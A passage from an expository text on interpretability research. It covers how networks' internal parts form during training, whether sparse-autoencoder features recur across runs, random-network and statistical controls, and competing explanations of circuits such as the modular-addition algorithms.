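Transplants provide a more direct test. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) gave language models a short period of training before their main training. After 10 million words of main training, these models had 45% lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, than models without this preparation. To find what carried the advantage, the study copied only the induction circuit into an untrained model. At 30 million words, the transplanted circuit still provided about 80% of the full benefit. This is unusually good evidence that the circuit is a real part by Glennan's strict standard, which requires that one can take a part out and study it elsewhere. The advantage shrank to 1% by 300 million words, as one would expect if ordinary training eventually builds the same circuit.

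### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

A simple test identifies induction heads at any checkpoint. Most features have no such test, and sparse autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce two dictionaries with no obvious way to match their entries. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. They used it to study subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural noun, in three models with about a billion parameters each.

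They estimated how much removing each feature would harm the choice of verb at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. These are three features from the model Pythia:

| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
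| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A model's parts can change while its accuracy stays level. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% to more than 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed roughly level, but new features continued to gain influence, and they tended to be more general than those they replaced. In the multilingual model BLOOM, some features that worked across several languages replaced features for particular languages. BLOOM's accuracy was similar at 55 and 341 billion tokens, but languages written in the Latin alphabet shared many more of their important features at the later checkpoint.

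These shares don't measure the size of the effects, so a feature with effects of 0.01, 0.01 and 0 gets the same shares as one with effects of 1, 1 and 0. A crosscoder also computes each feature's activity from all its checkpoints, so some of the continuity between checkpoints may come from the method. Bayazit and colleagues add that their effect estimates don't guarantee causation and that labelling features is partly subjective.

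The apparent timing of a change depends on what researchers measure and how often they measure it. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden improvements are common but don't show up in the average loss. If a new skill lowers the loss by 1 on one token in a hundred, the average falls by only 0.01. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways, and found interpretable breakthroughs in arithmetic and English that were not visible in the average.

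The opposite mistake is to see several events as one. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) compared a normal version of the language model BERT with one in which the researchers had suppressed a kind of attention that follows grammatical structure. The normal model seemed to improve at using short and long contexts at once, while the altered model improved at them one after another. But the normal model's change came later in training, when the researchers saved checkpoints less often, which might explain why the improvements seemed simultaneous. If checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart, two parts that form 9,000 steps apart can first appear in the same checkpoint.

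### Leftover parts and the case for studying training

A part can also remain after it stops being useful. Neurons that respond to only one category were once promising candidates for the meaningful parts of a network. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research found this selectivity harmed performance and was a remnant of early training, similar to the first-symbol rule in some bracket networks. Induction heads may also become less important. The paper cites evidence that models rely less on these heads for a task once the task is stored in their weights. In Şahin's normal model, many heads' tendency to match earlier sequences rose sharply and then declined.

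Such cases support the main argument of Biderman and colleagues, that researchers should study how training produces a model's behaviour as well as how the finished model works. An explanation of one model may apply only to its own weights, while an explanation of the training process applies to every model the process produces. They describe three increasingly difficult goals: predicting a property before training ends, correcting training that is going wrong, and designing training to produce desired properties. They also cite a study in which the general mechanism for a task stayed the same across checkpoints while the neurons involved kept changing. A claim that a particular neuron does a job may therefore be true of one checkpoint but not the next.

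A system's history, though, is only indirect evidence of whether the finished system contains a part. *What Survives the Reset* also describes an induction circuit built by hand, using measurements from a trained model. This circuit had not developed through learning, yet it gave an untrained network the same head start as the full set of trained weights did.

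## Comparison across related systems and with random controls

An engineer who opens one teapot warming plate and finds a small metal disc near the middle can't be sure that it is the thermostat. If ten more plates of the same model contain the disc, and plates that don't regulate their temperature lack it, the case is much stronger. Researchers make similar comparisons with neural networks by looking for a suspected part in other training runs, larger and smaller networks, and networks of other designs. They also try their methods on networks with random weights. Training has built no parts in these, so a good method should find fewer than in trained networks.

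Neither comparison is decisive. The disc might be in every plate because the factory prints the serial number on it. The ceramic plate would keep tea just as warm without the disc, but that is no evidence against the disc being the thermostat in the first plate.

Networks trained on similar text may share a pattern because the text contains it, or because researchers analysed them all in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example of the second cause. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but every dictionary of features in the collection had started from the same random seed, which probably contributed to the match.

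Researchers also disagree about how much recurrence to expect. Ronge and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which all models converge on the same basic components, from weak universality, in which they converge only as far as their tasks, data and designs are alike. They assumed the weak form when they used Llama 3.1 to assess claims about Claude.

### Training a dictionary twice

When two separately trained networks seem to have different features, the difference may come from the networks or from the analysis. Paulo and Belrose ruled out differences between networks by analysing a single network twice. They trained two sparse autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 32,768 entries, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The two training runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

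Each entry has one direction for detecting its feature and another for writing it back. To compare the dictionaries, an algorithm paired their entries one to one, separately for each type of direction, so that the paired directions were as similar as possible on average. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. An entry counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of entries were shared. The figure was 30% for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries per dictionary.

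When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the entries in each were absent from the other eight. This is far more than we would expect if the network had many more features than one dictionary can hold and each dictionary caught a random sample of them. An entry would then have a 58% chance of being absent from any one other dictionary, but only a 0.58⁸ ≈ 1.3% chance of being absent from all eight. So the entries aren't all equally easy to find. Some turn up repeatedly, while others may depend on a single random start.

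An entry can have an accurate description without recurring in other dictionaries. One entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The entry matched to it in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. On average, though, entries that recurred in more dictionaries had better descriptions.

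Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations rather than a complete list of the features the network uses. Entries that keep recurring are still better candidates for real parts than the rest, but how often they recur also depends on the method. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries, rose with longer training, and was higher for an older kind of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries of that older kind, had found more than 90% of entries in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* similarly warns in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

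### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 small. They found that a larger dictionary adds features that a smaller one missed and also rearranges the features the smaller one already had.

Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every entry in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 for the smallest dictionary and 0.29 for the second-smallest. The smallest dictionary was therefore missing information, not just dividing it up more coarsely.

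Other entries in larger dictionaries combine entries that a smaller one already has. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one entry for each colour and each shape needs six entries and uses two at a time to describe a coloured shape. A dictionary with one entry for each combination, such as "blue square", needs nine but uses only one at a time. The penalty on using many entries at once favours the dictionary of nine, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

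To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on a dictionary's 49,152 entries. It rewrote each entry as a sum of about four simpler ones. An entry for Albert Einstein was split into simpler entries that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the simpler entries, a language model picked the right original entry from five options 73% of the time. But the simpler entries accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original ones, so the Einstein entry may contain something they leave out.

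The cosine cut-off can't show whether an entry is new or a mixture. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it barely counts as a match. An equal mixture of three has a cosine of 0.58 with each and counts as new, although it adds nothing. Leask and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking that entries below the cut-off tended to improve the smaller dictionary's reconstructions. Finding out whether the network itself has a part for Einstein would require intervening on the network to test whether it processes Einstein differently from other famous German scientists.

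### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same tools to Pythia models and to copies with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 entries from each dictionary, then scored how well each description picked out the words that activated its entry. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained model. For the smallest models, they scored worse for the random copies.

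In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred. The descriptions then scored close to chance. This suggests that the random networks still responded consistently to each word.

A random network can preserve a good deal of structure from its input. Let z be a long list that records which words or topics are present, with most entries zero, and let x = Dz be the numbers the network receives. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

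Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The list z is unchanged, but the directions are now the columns of WD instead of D. A dictionary trained on this layer could therefore recover an entry for "coffee" even though W is random. Real layers aren't purely linear, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks could preserve sparse structure and perhaps add to it.

Features found in a random network are not necessarily illusions, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The network carries information about coffee, and a dictionary may describe that information accurately, but the network has not been trained to use it. A random network is therefore a good control for testing whether training built a part, but a poor one for testing whether an activation carries information.

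Trained and random networks did differ in how many words their entries responded to. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random copies, entries in later layers usually still responded to only one or a few words. Averaging the scores of the descriptions hid this difference, because a description such as "responds to the word coffee" is easy to write and check. Other researchers had found that dictionaries recovered far more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Unlike a word, a useful chess pattern, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't a single symbol in the network's input.

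### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network trained and randomised the dictionary. Their most successful version started each entry's writing direction at random and made it keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with that start. These are its scores beside those of ordinary dictionaries:

| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Directions kept near a random start |
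|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test replaces some entries' values for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its output about which language people speak in Paris.

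Dictionaries whose entries must stay near a random start could still learn quite a lot. The model has 2,304 dimensions at the layer studied, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Yet an entry that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the writing directions completely, the share of variation reconstructed fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6.

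The comparison still shows that more than one dictionary can score well. Two entries with perpendicular random starts could each reach a cosine of 0.6 with the same feature but have a cosine of only 0.36 with each other. They might serve much the same function, but they would count as unrelated in Paulo and Belrose's comparison.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all very common ones, while reconstructing about 71% of the variation. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less repeatable than the older kind. A more repeatable kind may therefore not be more accurate, although this experiment didn't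 include the older kind.

Some methods do pass a random control. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) look for features in how a network's output responds to small changes in its input. For an image, this gives a map of the pixels that matter. Some older maps of this type looked nearly the same for trained and untrained networks. Walker and colleagues report that their maps are uninformative for random networks, and that larger models converge on the same features by their measure. Passing the control shows that the results depend on training, but not that each feature is a separate part.

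### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found activity in its brain that correlated with the task. A scan covers thousands of small regions, and a test with a 5% false positive rate will pick out about 50 in every thousand by chance. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test when they run many.

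*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a language model with random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, many measures of its activity appeared to be related to whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests should remove most of these findings. But a probe also predicted the sentiment of reviews it wasn't trained on, and the correction won't remove that result. The probe probably worked because a random network still preserves some information about which words a review contains.

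The paper's main proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would say in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. A question might be what the network would output if a certain activation were set to zero. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, researchers should report all of them, along with the uncertainty from using limited data. Joshi and colleagues call such a set an equivalence class, and compare it to two iron filings of which only one is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't tell them apart, but a magnet will.

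Randomised networks serve as a null hypothesis in this scheme. If training made no difference, a probe would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of doing better on the trained network than on each of 20 randomised copies. Other controls randomise a single layer, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained checkpoint, and each tests a different claim. The paper calls eliminating dead salmons "a low bar", because a method can pass and still leave several explanations that fit equally well.

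*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that evidence for a particular algorithm has to single it out, even if which algorithm a network implements is a fact that doesn't depend on the questions researchers choose. This seems right, but more than one algorithm can fit the evidence equally well for different reasons. Researchers may have asked too few questions, or the network may have several pathways that can each do the job, like a teapot plate with two heating wires. In the first case, asking more questions should rule out some of the candidates. In the second, an explanation of the network should mention all of the pathways.

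### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit as a complete network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to describe each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, 536 sets of descriptions fit each circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543.

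A simpler network shows how one circuit can have several descriptions. It has two hidden units with values 2A + B and A + 2B, and its output depends on their sum.

| A | B | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

If we call the first unit "on" whenever it is above 0.5, it computes "A or B". If we call the second "on" only when it is above 2.5, it computes "A and B". The output is then "A or B, but not both", which is XOR. But it is equally valid to swap the two cut-offs, and then each unit computes the other's function. A more natural description is that the network counts its active inputs, but an analysis that allows only logic gates can't find it.

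When both inputs are 1, setting the first unit to 0 lowers the sum to 3 and changes the output to 1. If the first unit computed "A or B", the output should have stayed at 0, so this intervention refutes that description. The same intervention on the second unit refutes the other description.

Interventions didn't narrow the explanations of the real network to one, however. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that matched the algorithms' steps in interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

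Many of the 85 circuits may overlap or include units that make no difference, and the existence of several sufficient circuits may just reflect redundancy in the network. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few cases to match. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations per function fell as functions were added, up to about four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. The problem is therefore not confined to XOR, though counts from such small networks are weak evidence of how many explanations would survive more varied tests on a language model.

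### Line lengths in other models

Gurnee and colleagues described a representation of line length in a single closed model. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for it in open models from five families. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of up to 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged, and how well a linear probe could read the number of characters since the last break.

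| Model | Line breaks predicted | Variation in position explained by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 87% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 85% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 72% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 36% |

As in the original study, the average activations for successive positions formed a smooth curve in most of the models. Three dimensions captured 94–98% of its variation in every model except GPT-2, where they captured 79%. The dictionaries for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 contained entries that were active over particular stretches of the line, much like the ten features in Claude. The layer that represented position most clearly ranged from layer 3 to layer 18, depending on the model.

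GPT-2 is a natural control because it rarely breaks lines correctly and has the weakest representation of position. Size doesn't explain this, since the largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of line breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia 410M. The difference probably comes from the text each model was trained on. But Pythia 160M represents position about as clearly as Pythia 410M and predicts far fewer breaks. A model can evidently carry this information without using it well, and T-Tech didn't intervene to test which models use it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the representation recurs, but weaker evidence that it does the same job in every model.

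T-Tech found that the curve turned anticlockwise in Llama and Qwen but clockwise in Gemma 2 and GPT-2. This difference may come from the analysis, because the sign of each axis is arbitrary in the method used to draw the curve, and reversing one axis reverses the direction in which the curve turns.

### One algorithm for modular addition, or two?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the name Clock for the angle-adding method that a small transformer had learned for modular addition. They argued that some similar networks use another method, which they called Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers around a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two numbers it is adding.

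To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, it starts with points at 270° and 150°. Their midpoint lies at 210°, half a radius from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, the sum of the two angles, so the answer is again 2 o'clock. This fails if the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, although the first pair adds up to 12 and the second to 10.

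The two algorithms therefore give different scores to a possible answer c. If w is the angle between successive numbers, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

In the Pizza formula, the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network whose attention was fixed, but not in one that could learn where to attend. When they reduced the first network's input to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. With one circle, the network's accuracy was 33% overall and zero for certain differences. Its accuracy was 91% with three circles, which arrange the numbers in different orders and so do not all fail on the same differences.

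This looked like a clear case of two networks doing one task with different parts. Then McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a common description based on the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, it is enough to know the answer's remainder after division by 3 and by 4. For 9 + 5 = 14, both remainders are 2, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that fits. A network can combine such clues by adding waves. If d is the distance between a possible answer and the right one, then

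cos(120° × d) + cos(90° × d)

is 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

The networks usually add numbers around a circle with a prime number of positions, such as 59, which has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues found that the networks use an approximate method instead. Each neuron follows a wave and is active for a set of answers that are close together on that wave, including the correct one. When several waves are combined, only the correct answer gets a high total. Neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention looked alike once the researchers renumbered the circle to give every wave the same frequency. The researchers also predicted that the number of waves would grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, and found that it did.

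In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped all the neurons that share a representation, compared the groups across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm with equivalent representations. The circle itself is undisputed, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity, citing seven earlier studies that found it.

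Systems that fit the same description don't always have the same parts. Both teapot plates reduce their heating as they get warmer, which is useful to know, but it doesn't mean the ceramic plate has a thermostat. McCracken and colleagues make a similar point about their own algorithm, which they call a template that different circuits can carry out in different ways. The 2023 measurements are still valid, and someone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong still needs to know how its scores depend on the difference between the numbers. The waves and circles are good candidates for parts that recur, but the evidence is less clear for the steps that combine them.

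### The same part with a different job

Biologists call structures in different species homologous if they descend from the same structure in a common ancestor, even if their functions now differ. Two of the tiny bones that carry sound through the human ear are homologous to bones that form the jaw joint in reptiles. The human jaw joint does the same job as the reptile's, but different bones form it. Someone who matched the two animals by function alone would pair the jaw joints and miss the link between the human ear bones and the reptile jaw bones. Biologists establish homology by looking at where a structure lies relative to its neighbours, how it develops in the embryo, and intermediate forms in fossils.

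Networks trained from separate random starts have no common ancestor that already contained the part. Their circles are more like the wings of birds and insects, which evolved separately and serve the same purpose. But many language models are modified copies of the same earlier model, so it makes sense to ask whether their parts are homologous. Researchers could follow a direction from the original into each copy, as Bayazit and colleagues followed features from one checkpoint to the next. If the direction survives but later layers in one copy use it for something else, that copy has lost one part and gained another under a functional definition, whereas by the biologist's standard it has kept the same part with a new function.
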